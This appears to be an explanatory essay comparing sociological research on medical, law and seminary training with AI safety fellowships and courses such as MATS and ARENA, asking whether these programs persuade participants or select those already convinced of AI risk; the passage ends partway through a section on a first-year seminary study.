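# What studies of professional training suggest about AI safety training programs

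## What is professional socialization, and which AI safety programs might it describe?

Professional socialization is the process by which trainees take on the values, habits and self-image of an occupation along with its skills. A medical student learns to read an electrocardiogram, and over the same years she may come to think of herself as a doctor and to see staying past the end of a shift as part of the job. Sociologists have studied this process since the 1950s, mostly in medical and law schools and sometimes in seminaries. Others have studied the related question of whether people join social movements because they already hold the movement's beliefs or acquire those beliefs after joining.

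AI safety is research and policy work aimed at reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people enter the field through courses, fellowships and residencies run by small independent organisations outside universities. Like medical schools, these programs teach skills, put newcomers in contact with established practitioners and give them something to show employers. They may also change participants' beliefs, particularly about how dangerous AI is.

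### The terms

Graduates of a school may agree with each other because the people who applied, got in and stayed already agreed, so their agreement does not show that the school produced it. This explanation is called selection. For instance, prosecutors might favour harsher sentences than other lawyers do because law students who favoured harsher sentences sought jobs as prosecutors.

Anticipatory socialization, which means adopting a group's values before joining it in the hope of belonging, makes training harder to distinguish from selection. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton defined the concept, which goes back to a 1949 study of the United States military. In that study, privates who modelled their attitudes on those of officers were promoted more often than privates who did not. Similarly, an undergraduate who wants to be a lawyer might start arguing both sides of every question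 a year before her first law lecture. A survey on her first day would count her as someone who had always thought that way, even though she had changed her mind before she arrived.

A school's formal curriculum is what it lists in the syllabus and tests in exams, such as a medical school's lectures on patient consent. Its hidden curriculum is what trainees learn from how people behave, what is customary and what gets rewarded. For example, students who see a senior surgeon rush a patient through the consent form without anyone objecting may learn to treat consent as a formality.

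An epistemic community is a network of people who share values, causal beliefs and standards for what counts as knowledge. Cardiologists form one if they agree that preventing strokes is worth a drug's side effects, that high blood pressure causes strokes, and that randomized trials are the way to test such causal claims. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) applies the term to AI safety, and argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one. They were drawn together by an interest in effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the long-term future matters a great deal morally) and threats to human survival.

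The belief at issue, the AI risk view, is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that preventing this deserves priority. It combines a claim about likelihood with a claim about what to do, and people can accept one without the other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may think that is reason enough for urgency, or may think other problems are more pressing.

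Opinion on both claims varies a good deal. Kestin and Soares (2026) compare several earlier surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These figures don't show whether the view is correct, and training can move people toward true beliefs as well as false ones.

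### The usual route into the field

People often start by reading, alone or in a student group. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people), follows online forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. This stage has no fixed length or enrolment, but later programs expect it. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a course or events with a university group.

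BlueDot Impact offers the best-known of those first courses. According to its *About us* page, the organization began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, taught its first AI safety course to 400 people in 2022, and has now taught over 10,000 people, including those in its biosecurity courses. The courses are free, and participants take them online in small cohorts.

Technical training comes next for people who want to do research on AI models. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a programming bootcamp in London where participants work in pairs through exercises on building, interpreting and testing models. It pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. One of its four stated goals is to integrate participants into the existing AI safety community. A medical school would seldom state such a goal so directly. Socialization, in the sense of joining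 a group and learning its ways, is therefore partly a stated aim of ARENA, and only the question about belief remains open.

A trainee may then try research under supervision. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs students and working professionals with experienced mentors for part-time projects. Many past participants had never done research before joining.

Alumni of these programs often aim for MATS, a full-time fellowship. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks of mentored research with a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals, and counted 446 earlier fellows. It moved to three cohorts a year with a 10-week program this autumn, and reported 631 alumni in its call for winter 2027. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and usually see a research manager weekly as well. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in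 late 2025, MATS concluded that fellowships serve as hiring pipelines because they let an organisation observe a candidate for months.

Some fellows stay on for something like a residency, with funding, continued mentorship and office space shared with others in the field. MATS runs such an extension from its own offices. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, offers a shorter extension to fellows with strong projects. Its fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also hosts the ARENA bootcamp, several other training programs and research organisations such as Apollo Research. A person can therefore do a bootcamp, a fellowship and a job in the same building.

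| Stage | Program | Length | Format and setting | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours, in one week or spread over several | Online, in cohorts | Over 10,000 people in all |
| Technical training | ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | In person, shared office in London | About 30 places in October 2026 |
| Mentored project | SPAR | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week | Remote, part-time | More than 130 projects in spring 2026 |
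| Full-time fellowship | MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, 40 hours a week | Mostly in person, Berkeley and London | 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 |
| Residency | MATS extension | 6 to 12 months | MATS offices or another approved place | Roughly 80% of the fellows who apply get in |
| Residency | Pivotal extension | Up to 6 months | Workspace and mentorship | Open to strong projects from a cohort of about 25 |

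A BlueDot course takes at most 40 hours, while a 12-week MATS fellowship takes 480, spent mostly among people who work on the same problems. If professional socialization happens anywhere on this route, the fellowship and the residency are the more likely places.

Not everyone takes the steps in order. MATS accepts people with no background in AI safety, and of the 26 people who finished ARENA's round in June 2026, eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

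### Two explanations and what each predicts

MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who graduated before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. This could be because the program persuaded them that the work matters, or because it admitted a small number of people who already thought so from a large pool of applicants (about 2,200 for summer 2026).

Surveys at entry and exit could show whether a program changes participants' views or selects people who already hold them. Suppose graduates of a fellowship put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% on average, while similar researchers outside it say 10%. If the training persuaded them, their estimates would have started near 10% and risen during the program, whereas selection would mean they started near 40% and barely changed. A result in between is quite possible, since a program can attract people who already lean toward a view and then strengthen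 it.

News about AI may shift everyone's estimate over a summer, so the test should compare the change among fellows with the change among similar people who did not attend, a method called difference-in-differences. Dropout can also look like persuasion. If the doubters leave halfway, the average belief will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each person only with their own earlier answers, as a panel study does, and by continuing to survey those who quit. The problem may be small within a single program. ARENA's latest round, for example, started with 27 people and lost one. But it may be large between programs, because people who find an introductory course unconvincing presumably don't go on to a bootcamp.

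A person who arrives at MATS already convinced looks like a case of selection, but a BlueDot course or a year in a student group may have convinced her. Her agreement on arrival shows only that MATS didn't persuade her. To learn what effect these stages have together, researchers would have to question people before their first reading group and then follow them for years.

### What anyone has measured directly

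No published study appears to have done this, or to have measured the AI risk view at entry and exit in even one of these programs with a comparison group. Most of what can be said about socialization in AI safety training therefore comes from comparing findings about doctors, lawyers, seminarians and activists with descriptions of the AI safety field.

Ahmed and colleagues give the most sustained of those descriptions. They examine how the community maintains itself through web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, summarises the work as an ethnography that found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. Those are plausible channels for socialization, but an account of a community's practices cannot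 show how much any one member's beliefs changed, or whether she already held them when she joined.

The programs' own surveys come closer. ARENA surveyed all 26 participants in its June 2026 round before the first day and again on the last day. Their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. In two earlier rounds it rose from 7.9 to 8.4 and from 7.7 to 8.4. Confidence started high and increased in all three rounds, which is what one would expect if both explanations are partly true. But the question measured confidence in a career choice, not beliefs about catastrophe. Participants in the latest round also rated their skill at evaluating language models at 3.7 before the program and 7.3 at the end, and people who have just become good at a job may well feel surer that it suits them, whatever they think about extinction. ARENA had no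 comparison group either.

In 2025, MATS asked its alumni what they had gained from the program. Of the 123 who answered, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A change of outlook was not among the leading answers, but the categories were about careers and were unlikely to prompt that answer. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to reply.

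The nearest measurement for the AI risk view itself comes from an evening lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke, and Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, put objections to him. The audience answered the same questions before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The survey offered only seven ranges to choose from, and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

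The audience's estimates show both selection and persuasion. Before Soares spoke, their mean was about 34 points above the mean for AI researchers in 2023, and his talk and the discussion added about 6. The ratio of these two figures deserves little weight, because the Harvard respondents were asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded and because more than two years of AI progress separate the two surveys. Estimates rose mainly among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. It is a little surprising that people who knew the arguments well had not arrived with higher estimates than those who did not, as they should have if exposure steadily built up belief.

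The study has obvious weaknesses as evidence about training. One of its two authors gave the talk, the audience answered the questions again before leaving, and nobody checked later whether the change lasted. A one-hour lecture also involves none of the shared work or mentorship that socialization is supposed to depend on.

Better data would not be hard to collect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts rate nine statements before and after a set reading, including the statement that artificial general intelligence is too far off to worry about. A fellowship could ask its participants to rate the same statements on its first and last days. Some organisers have already done something similar. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them offered to share, but only privately,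 data on participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after the first two Alignment Jams, which are short research hackathons.

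## How much do medical school and law school change what students believe?

Researchers who followed the same law students through school found small changes in their political views and larger ones in their career plans. One class at the University of Wisconsin moved about a quarter of a point to the right on a six-point political scale in about 20 months. Over the same period, the share who hoped for a job involving some social reform fell from 49% to 36%. The evidence from medical schools is harder to quantify, and sociologists have argued since the 1950s about whether medical students take on the profession's values at all during school.

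### The dispute over medical students

In the early 1950s Merton and his colleagues at Columbia University began to study how students became doctors at three medical schools, chiefly Cornell's. Merton, George Reader and Patricia Kendall published early results in *The Student-Physician* (1957). They saw a medical school as part of the profession, where doctors pass on their values and standards to newcomers. The group combined repeated questionnaires with interviews and observation over the four years of the course, according to Bloom's review of the field's first 15 years, *The Sociology of Medical Education* (1965).

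Mary Jean Huntington, a member of the Columbia group, asked students whether they had thought of themselves as doctors or students when they last dealt with a patient. With each year of school, more of them said doctors. Renée Fox, another member, described students learning to act when the medical facts were uncertain, and to care about patients while keeping some emotional distance. In the group's account, the faculty treated students as junior colleagues, and students held each other to standards they shared with the faculty.

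Sociologists from the University of Chicago saw something quite different at the University of Kansas. Howard Becker started the fieldwork in autumn 1955 and, by his own account, had very little idea what he was going to investigate. *How I Learned What a Crock Was* (Becker, 1993) describes the six weeks he spent accompanying six third-year students to classes, ward rounds and physical examinations.

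On one of those rounds a student dismissed a talkative patient as a "crock". Becker asked what the word meant, and kept asking for most of a week, testing each definition on the next patient. He and the students settled on a person with many complaints and no physical disease that anyone could find. Students disliked such patients because they took a long time to examine and had no heart murmur or other finding to learn from. The teachers pointed out that an ordinary practice would be full of these patients, but the students didn't change their minds. They were short of time and wanted to spend it on things they couldn't learn from books.

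Becker took this as a sign that students judge patients by what a student needs. The episode only partly supports him, because students also disliked crocks for having nothing to cure, and their teachers shared their hope of dramatic cures. The faculty also shared the students' preference for first-hand experience over book learning, and sometimes dismissed published research that didn't match their own cases. Some of what Becker saw looks a lot like students picking up the outlook of doctors.

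*Boys in White* (1961), the full study by Becker and three colleagues, draws on daily interviews and on observation in classes, wards, laboratories and operating theatres. In a passage that Bloom quotes, they argue that Kansas students did not take on a professional role, because the school kept denying them responsibility, which reminded them that they weren't doctors. Instead, the students worked out together how to survive the course. They were cooperative in front of the faculty but much more critical among themselves.

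The findings may have differed because the schools were different. Kansas was a state school with a traditional curriculum, while Cornell was private and experimenting with new ways of teaching. Becker's group rejected this explanation and called Kansas typical. Bloom doubted that any school was typical. Other researchers had found that medical schools of the same size and funding admitted different kinds of students, and that the values of students and faculty varied across 14 schools. He concluded that both groups had accurately described a real kind of school.

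That seems fair, but it doesn't show how much the average medical student changes, and neither can a close study of one or three schools. It does suggest that the amount of change depends on whether senior people treat trainees as colleagues or as pupils. A MATS fellow who does research with a mentor is probably closer to the Cornell student than to the Kansas one.

### Whether medical students lose their idealism

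The psychologist Leonard Eron tried to measure idealism by testing medical, law and nursing students for cynicism, by which he meant a contemptuous belief that people are insincere and act out of self-interest. He retested the same students as they went through school. Medical students became more cynical, while law and nursing students became less so. Age or the mood of the time is therefore unlikely to explain the medical students' change.

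However, medical students started out much more humanitarian than law students and finished at about the same level. Their low cynicism on arrival might partly reflect what they thought a future doctor ought to say. Other researchers found similar declines using different questionnaires, but newcomers could give the expected answers to those as well.

In "The Fate of Idealism in Medical School" (1958), Becker and Blanche Geer objected to the interpretation, arguing that students replace naive ideas about medicine with more specific and realistic ones, much as people do in other walks of life. For example, a first-year student might agree that patients always tell their doctors the truth. After a year on the wards she will probably disagree, and she may score as more cynical on a test even if she cares about her patients as much as before.

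Fox also thought that students were maturing, although she believed that medical training produced the attitudes a doctor needs. The Columbia and Chicago groups were closer on this point than their reputations suggest. David Caplovitz, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Columbia, even found that values played little part in how students and teachers judged each other. Students named teachers as outstanding, and teachers considered students most promising, because of their skill and knowledge.

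The medical schools at Cornell and Colorado each tried a controlled experiment, which might have settled the question. Each set up a program to teach students to attend to a patient's emotions and circumstances as well as the disease, and compared students who took it with a control group. At Colorado, the researchers failed to make sure that both groups treated similar patients, and Bloom found the results disappointing. Cornell's full report was still in preparation when he wrote.

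More recent research also tends to find that medical students lose empathy or idealism. *The Resurgence of Medical Education in Sociology* (Jenkins, Underman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 200 articles and books published since 2000 and reports a significant drop in empathy during training. It suggests that students may shed empathy to protect themselves from stress. According to *Decline of medical student idealism in the first and second year* (2013), some studies find that idealism begins to decline in the third year of American medical school. Students usually move from lectures to hospital wards that year, so work with patients may matter more than anything on the syllabus.

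There are signs of selection here too. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which students with degrees in the humanities and some social sciences entered medical school with more empathy than science graduates, and still had more after four years of the same training.

School may also matter less as a career goes on. In the 1950s Osler Peterson and his colleagues watched general practitioners at work in North Carolina and compared the quality of their care with their medical school records. Among doctors aged 28 to 35, those with better records gave somewhat better care. After 35 the relationship almost disappeared, which Bloom attributes to the influence of medical practice. Peterson measured competence, not beliefs, but doctors' values could presumably also shift toward those of their workplace.

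### A law school class, surveyed twice

In the late 1960s and 1970s, critics complained that American law schools took in idealists and turned out business lawyers. They said that most required courses dealt with business matters, and that teachers drilled students in narrow points of case law without asking whether the law was fair. Erlanger and Klegon (1978) pointed out in *Socialization Effects of Professional School* that nobody had tested whether law school changed students in this way by questioning the same students twice, and they did this at the University of Wisconsin.

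In the summer of 1973, Erlanger and Klegon sent a questionnaire to all incoming first-year students at one law school. About 290 students enrolled that autumn, of whom 204 had answered. In March 1975, during the second year, 205 of the roughly 260 students who remained answered much the same questions. Too few non-white students replied to analyze, so the study covers only white students who had stayed enrolled throughout. Erlanger and Klegon had complete records for 136 of them, about 63% of those eligible.

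Students described their politics with one of six labels, which Erlanger and Klegon numbered from 1 to 6: conservative, moderate conservative, middle of the road, liberal, left-liberal and radical. The average fell from 4.17 to 3.93, from just above liberal to just below it. It would fall by about that much if a quarter of the class moved one label to the right and everyone else stayed put. Students rated statements about the law from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). In the table below, "pro bono" work is legal work that a lawyer does free or at a reduced price for people who can't afford the usual fee.

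| Question | Summer 1973 | March 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Political self-placement (1 to 6) | 4.17 | 3.93 |
| Lawyers should set trends in working for social change (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Pro bono work is part of a lawyer's obligation (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Corporate complexity creates a lawyer's most important work (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| The chance to do pro bono work will definitely not be important in choosing a job | 28% | 56% |
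| Wants a job with at least some social reform in it five years after graduating | 49% | 36% |

The students' opinions about the law changed very little. Their belief that lawyers have an obligation to do pro bono work fell by 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was the largest change on any of the five statements about lawyers' work. At the start they disagreed that corporate work mattered most, and by the end they disagreed slightly more.

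Erlanger and Klegon checked whether law school teaches students that proper lawyers don't do reform work, even if it leaves their politics unchanged. They asked students to rate 24 legal jobs from 1 to 9 by how much each used a lawyer's special skills. Ratings rose most for planning very large estates (by 0.77) and for tax work in a very large firm (by 0.63). They fell most for political defence work like that of the radical lawyer William Kunstler (by 0.82) and for investigations of government agencies like those of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader (by 0.67). In interviews, students said that Nader had no client and didn't need a law degree for what he did. Ratings for major lawsuits over desegregation or benefits for the poor hardly changed. The students had apparently learned a narrower idea of legal skill, but not to look down on reformers who went to court.

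The students also didn't grow more alike. Their answers should have become more similar over time if teachers were sending a consistent message. But the average spread of the job ratings stayed almost exactly the same, and students disagreed more about the duty to do pro bono work at the end than at the beginning. Individual students did change their answers a good deal. Nearly half chose a different political label the second time, usually a neighbouring one, and as many as 70% gave a different answer on some other questions. Much of this may be chance, since people's answers to the same question vary from day to day.

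Students' plans changed more than their opinions. The share who said pro bono opportunities would definitely not be important in choosing a job doubled from 28% to 56%, and the share who wanted to spend at least a fifth of their working time on pro bono work fell from 36% to 22%. About half the class still hoped to give it at least a tenth of their time, compared with the roughly 6% given by the average lawyer in private practice.

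Erlanger and Klegon had no control group, which is the study's main weakness. The country's politics might have shifted between 1973 and 1975, or students might have become less radical as they grew older and took on responsibilities. Erlanger and Klegon thought their figures were more likely to overstate law school's influence than to understate it.

Law school may have changed students more than the surveys showed. The second survey took place more than a year before graduation, and a questionnaire could easily miss the gradual growth of a professional identity. All 15 students interviewed in 1976 said the biggest change was learning to think like a lawyer, which meant reasoning formally and seeing several sides of a problem. But the main finding, that political attitudes changed only slightly, is probably right for law schools of that period. Most observers agree that the first year is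 the most intense, and two other studies at quite different law schools produced very similar results.

### Why students gave up public interest careers

*From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (Bliss, 2018) lists several surveys at other law schools that found much larger drops in the share of students who wanted public interest work, such as legal aid, civil rights or environmental law. At Harvard, 70% of entering students said they preferred such careers, but by the third year only 2% planned to take public interest jobs. At the University of Denver, the share planning on a public interest job fell from 33% to about 17%. The Harvard figures exaggerate the change in outlook because they compare students' preferences at entry with their plans in the third year.

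Many scholars blame first-year law classes, where students learn to argue for any client and to set aside their moral reactions to a case. A few sceptics, such as the legal scholar Todd Berger, doubt that students change at all. They think students wanted money from the beginning and claimed otherwise because it sounded better.

Bliss tested these explanations at one highly ranked law school with a reputation for public interest work. Between 2008 and 2014 he followed 66 students from three entering classes and conducted 153 interviews with them. He also sat in on careers events and on the interviews that firms held at a hotel near the campus. Eighteen of the students said in their first year that they intended to do public interest work, but accepted internships at large private firms in their second. Another 19 stuck with public interest work, and 21 had intended to join large firms all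 along.

He also asked students to draw "identity maps" showing where being a lawyer fit among other parts of their lives, such as race, gender and politics. In their first year, the students who later switched to firms tended to put the lawyer's role in the centre, overlapping with the rest. By the second year, they often put it at the edge.

Bliss found that most of these students had sincerely wanted public interest careers but had only a vague idea of what the jobs were. They sounded surer in front of friends than in his interviews. Among first-year students who wanted to do public interest work, admitting an interest in a firm was almost taboo, and classmates who did risked being called sellouts.

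A year of classes did not change the students' minds. Most spent the following summer with a public interest organisation or in a government office, and most of them enjoyed it. At the end of that summer they still generally thought badly of large firms, but they applied to them. The firms were hiring then, whereas public interest employers mostly hired in the third year or later. Many of those employers also expected new lawyers to win their own funding through competitive fellowships. Students described applying to firms as a way of keeping an option open. They had debts to repay, and in some cases parents to support, and didn't want to risk waiting for a job that might not exist.

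Students' opinions of the firms began to shift during the interviews. They had to explain to one firm after another why someone with a history of public interest work wanted to join it. One student had no clear interest in litigation but said he did because he thought interviewers would want to hear it. He told Bliss that "because I was saying it so much I started to believe it". Bliss explains this with a theory from social psychology that people who are unsure what they think often work it out from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Students also found the interviewers friendlier and more liberal than they had expected.

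The shift was only partial. Months after accepting an offer, many of the 18 still disapproved of what large firms did and called themselves sellouts, and nearly all said they would leave after a few years. These students' opinions changed modestly, after they had already decided where to work.

Bliss gives more weight to recruitment than to the classroom because the students he studied had much the same opinions of firms before and after the first year, and changed them once they started interviewing. This is reasonable evidence of when their opinions changed, but he did not study what happened in class, and he acknowledges that first-year teaching may have prepared students for what came later. He also studied only 18 students at one elite school, some of whom were looking for work in the worst job market for decades.

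He also disagrees with the sceptics, partly because several students were so distressed about deciding to apply to firms that they are unlikely to have planned it all along. But his interviews partly support the sceptics. If students overstate to friends how committed they are, they may do the same on a questionnaire, and some of the drop between the first year and the third would then reflect less exaggeration. Applicants to an AI safety fellowship might similarly exaggerate their worry about AI, which would hide any real persuasion afterwards.

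### The hiring market as a rival cause

The Wisconsin study includes a comparison that helps separate the effect of teaching from that of the job market. On a scale from 0 to 2, students rated how acceptable a job in a large firm would be, and the class averaged 0.65 on entry. Interest fell by 0.24 among students who never made the Dean's list, the school's roll of high achievers, and rose by 0.34 among those who made it three or four times. Both groups attended the same school, but the firms were far more likely to hire students with high marks. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the best students may also have absorbed the school's outlook more thoroughly, though none of their other attitudes seem to have set them apart in this way.

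Erlanger and Klegon also noticed that the largest changes came on questions about students' own future work, where news about jobs would matter most. Getting a job was the main worry of everyone they interviewed. One student with good marks and an interest in social reform told them, "I'll take whatever job I can get!" Students had also heard from recent graduates about long hours and concluded that they would have little time for pro bono cases. A student who plans to do less pro bono work for that reason has learned something about law firms but may not have changed her values.

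Three of Bliss's students had accepted positions with large firms, but the firms postponed or withdrew the offers, and all three went into public interest work after all. If law school had turned them into committed corporate lawyers, we might expect them to have looked for another firm. However, few firms were probably hiring in that recession, so the students may not have had much choice.

Money explains only part of this. Bliss reports that the size of a student's debt poorly predicts which job she takes, though students often blame their debts. The pay gap between firms and public interest employers predicts it somewhat better. An experiment at New York University found that students were more likely to choose public interest work if the school waived their tuition at the outset than if it promised to help with their loans later. The timing of the aid mattered, as did the timing of job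 offers for Bliss's students.

Friends can also help students stay on course for public interest careers. Several studies found that most of the students who kept to these careers were active in student groups devoted to that work. The groups may have kept their members committed, but it's just as possible that the most committed students were the ones who joined.

Law schools could also influence the profession without changing anyone's mind. Erlanger and Klegon suggest that what a school offers may determine who applies. Similarly, an AI safety fellowship might affect the field's opinions mainly through the kind of person its advertisements attract.

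Hiring probably pushes AI safety fellows in the opposite direction from law students. Law firms drew students away from the cause that had brought many of them to law school, while a fellowship such as MATS leads to employers that work to reduce the risks from AI. A fellow who wants one of those jobs has a reason to repeatedly describe the risk as serious in applications, and may come to believe it more firmly as a result. ARENA participants' growing confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them could also reflect better job prospects. A survey could check for both effects by asking about the danger separately from career plans, and by comparing participants who receive job offers with those who don't.

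If AI safety programs affect students as law schools did, exit surveys should find modest changes in belief and larger changes in plans. But beliefs about AI may change more easily than law students' politics. Most people have had political opinions for years by the time they reach law school, whereas someone starting an AI safety course may have first thought about human extinction a few months earlier. At the Harvard lecture, people who had heard only a little about the arguments changed their estimates most readily.

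## What does a seminary change in students who already believe?

Most students at seminaries, the schools that train clergy, believe in God long before they apply. *On Our Way* (Wheeler, 2014), a report on how people come to theological and rabbinical schools, found that interest in the ministry often begins early, with encouragement from parents, professors, churches and clergy.

Because their students already believe, seminaries are a useful comparison for AI safety programs, where many participants are probably worried about AI before the first day. Training can deepen, revise or weaken such a belief, but it can seldom create one. It may also leave the belief unchanged and affect other things, such as how often people pray or whose opinion they care about. The little evidence available suggests that students' core beliefs hardly change in their first months at seminary. Clergy with seminary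 training pray less than clergy without it, but it is much harder to tell whether seminary is the reason.

### Knowledge, attachment and friends

Finke and Dougherty (2002), in *The Effects of Professional Training*, distinguish two kinds of capital that clergy acquire at seminary. Social capital is the help, information and other resources that people get through relationships, such as the news of a vacant post that a young pastor might hear from a former classmate. Religious capital is a person's mastery of a particular religious culture and emotional attachment to it. Mastery includes knowing the Bible stories and when to say Amen. Attachment grows through prayer, ritual and religious experience.

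A student can master the history of a doctrine without feeling any closer to God. Finke and Dougherty think most seminaries concentrate on this kind of mastery because religious attachment is hard to teach or test in a classroom. In a dissertation on training for church leadership, Buzzell similarly concluded that seminaries can influence how students think about leadership but have less influence on their spiritual and psychological traits.

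Finke and Dougherty also argue that seminary moves a pastor's loyalties from the congregation to other clergy. A pastor without seminary training often comes from the congregation he serves and has most of his friends there, so he is reluctant to challenge its opinions. A seminary graduate has colleagues elsewhere, which makes it easier for her to disagree with her congregation but riskier to disagree with her profession. AI safety fellows also gain a professional network, which could have the same effect.

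The evidence for this argument consists of examples. In Nancy Ammerman's study of Southern Baptists, pastors who had trained at the denomination's own seminaries had closer ties to it than those who had trained elsewhere or not at all. Leaders of Calvary Chapel and the Vineyard, two fast-growing American churches, distrusted seminaries because students made friends with each other and grew distant from their congregations.

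Finke and Dougherty did test their claims about attachment, using a survey that Sandi Brunette-Hill sent to clergy in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, in 1994. They measured attachment by how many hours a week the clergy spent in prayer and meditation. About four-fifths of the sample had formal religious training. In the table below, "traditional mainline" covers long-established and mostly liberal Protestant churches, such as the Episcopal Church, and "sectarian" covers groups such as the Assemblies of God and the Salvation Army.

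| Clergy | Hours of prayer a week, no formal training | Hours of prayer a week, formal training |
|---|---|---|
| All denominations | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Traditional mainline | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Sectarian | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Catholic | Too few to compare | 6.7 |

The gap in weekly prayer between clergy with and without seminary training was 2.6 hours after Finke and Dougherty controlled for denomination, age, sex, race, experience, salary, church size and whether the job was full-time. Among clergy with training, those whose seminaries had emphasised spiritual formation, the deliberate cultivation of a student's faith, prayed more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of emphasis was associated with almost half an hour more prayer a week. Clergy who gave their seminary the top score would therefore pray about 2.8 hours more a week than those who gave it the bottom score, roughly the same as the gap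 between clergy with and without training.

Finke and Dougherty write that training reduces prayer, but they expected trained clergy to pray less largely because of selection. Congregations choose untrained clergy from among their own members for their visible devotion, whereas churches that hire professionals look more at qualifications. The untrained clergy may therefore have prayed more all along. Finke and Dougherty also note that students tend to choose seminaries that fit their existing beliefs, so those who already prayed a lot may have picked schools that valued prayer. The survey did not record anyone's habits before training. Only 36.3% of clergy replied, and most of the smallest sectarian churches did not reply.

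A national survey of 2,657 seminary graduates in 1996 came a little closer to measuring change, because it asked them to compare themselves with when they had started. Graduates who were more satisfied with their school's spiritual formation were more likely to say that their faith had grown stronger. But the growth could have caused the satisfaction, since someone whose faith has grown will probably think well of training meant to strengthen it. Graduates of academic master's and doctoral programs reported less growth in faith than those of more practical master's programs, which might mean that scholarship weakens attachment to the faith or that less devout students prefer scholarship.

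### Schools with opposite aims

Seminaries also differ in what they want students to become. Finke and Dougherty cite 1971 research by Jackson Carroll, who found that seminaries stressing Christian tradition and spiritual formation had theologically conservative graduates. Seminaries stressing tradition and awareness of the secular world had the most liberal graduates. Dallas Blanchard later found the same pattern among United Methodist clergy, and also found that graduates of the second kind of seminary paid more attention to social activism. Differences between denominations can't explain Blanchard's result because all the clergy were Methodist, but they could still have chosen seminaries that suited them.

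In 1997 Carroll and three colleagues published a close study of daily life at two American seminaries, one evangelical and one mainline. The evangelical faculty agreed on conservative theology and personal morality, and the mainline faculty on peace, justice and inclusiveness. Each school held up its own ideal of a good minister and gave students ideas, habits and skills for solving problems as pastors. Two graduates might both believe in God and still respond differently to a parishioner's divorce. Similarly, two people equally worried about AI might leave different programs, one convinced that the answer is technical research and the other that it is regulation.

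Some training teaches professionals to claim less authority. *Equals Before God* (Kleinman 1984) describes seminarians as "humanistic professionals" whose training played down the authority that separates clergy from the people they serve. A seminarian who fully absorbed this training could come out less inclined to act like an expert.

### First-year and third-year students

*Socialization into the Ministry* (1969) compares first-year and third-year students at each of 24 seminaries, using answers that 2,347 Protestant seminarians gave in 1962 and 1963. Research on other professions had suggested that trainees start with an altruistic or religious idea of the job and move toward a more detached one that stresses skill. The study looked for this shift in four attitudes. The first two were how far students saw the ministry in charismatic terms, roughly as a gift from God, and how much they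 valued communication skill in ministry. The other two were intrinsic religiosity, which treats faith as an end in itself, and extrinsic religiosity, which treats it as a means to something else, such as company or social standing.

Most of the seminaries showed the expected differences between year groups to some degree, but the differences between denominations were more striking. Students usually belong to a denomination before they enrol, so much of the difference between denominations probably came from the students' upbringing. But the denominations also ran many of the seminaries, so the schools may have widened these differences.

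Even a clear difference between first-year and third-year students would not prove that anyone had changed. Suppose 50 out of 100 first-year students think that a call from God matters more than professional skill. If 20 of those 50 drop out and nobody changes their mind, the share in the third year will be 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. It will look as though seminary has made students value professional skill more. The third-year students also enrolled two years earlier, when the school may have attracted or admitted different people.

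Newman (1971), in *Role Conflict in the Ministry and the Role of the Seminary*, compared first-year and graduating students at two other Protestant seminaries. At both schools, both groups preferred the same parts of a minister's work as practising clergy did. They may have chosen the ministry because they liked that work, or they may have learned what to like by watching their own ministers for years (anticipatory socialization).

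### The same students over a first year

Hydinger, Gooch and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *Formation Experiences of First-Year Students at a Progressive Christian Seminary* by questioning the same students in autumn 2023, January 2024 and April 2024. The school was a mainline Protestant seminary in the northeastern United States. Of the 39 students who agreed to take part, 34 agreed that being a spiritual or religious person was very important to them, three of them only slightly. The researchers analysed written answers from 35 students in the autumn, 27 in January and 24 in April.

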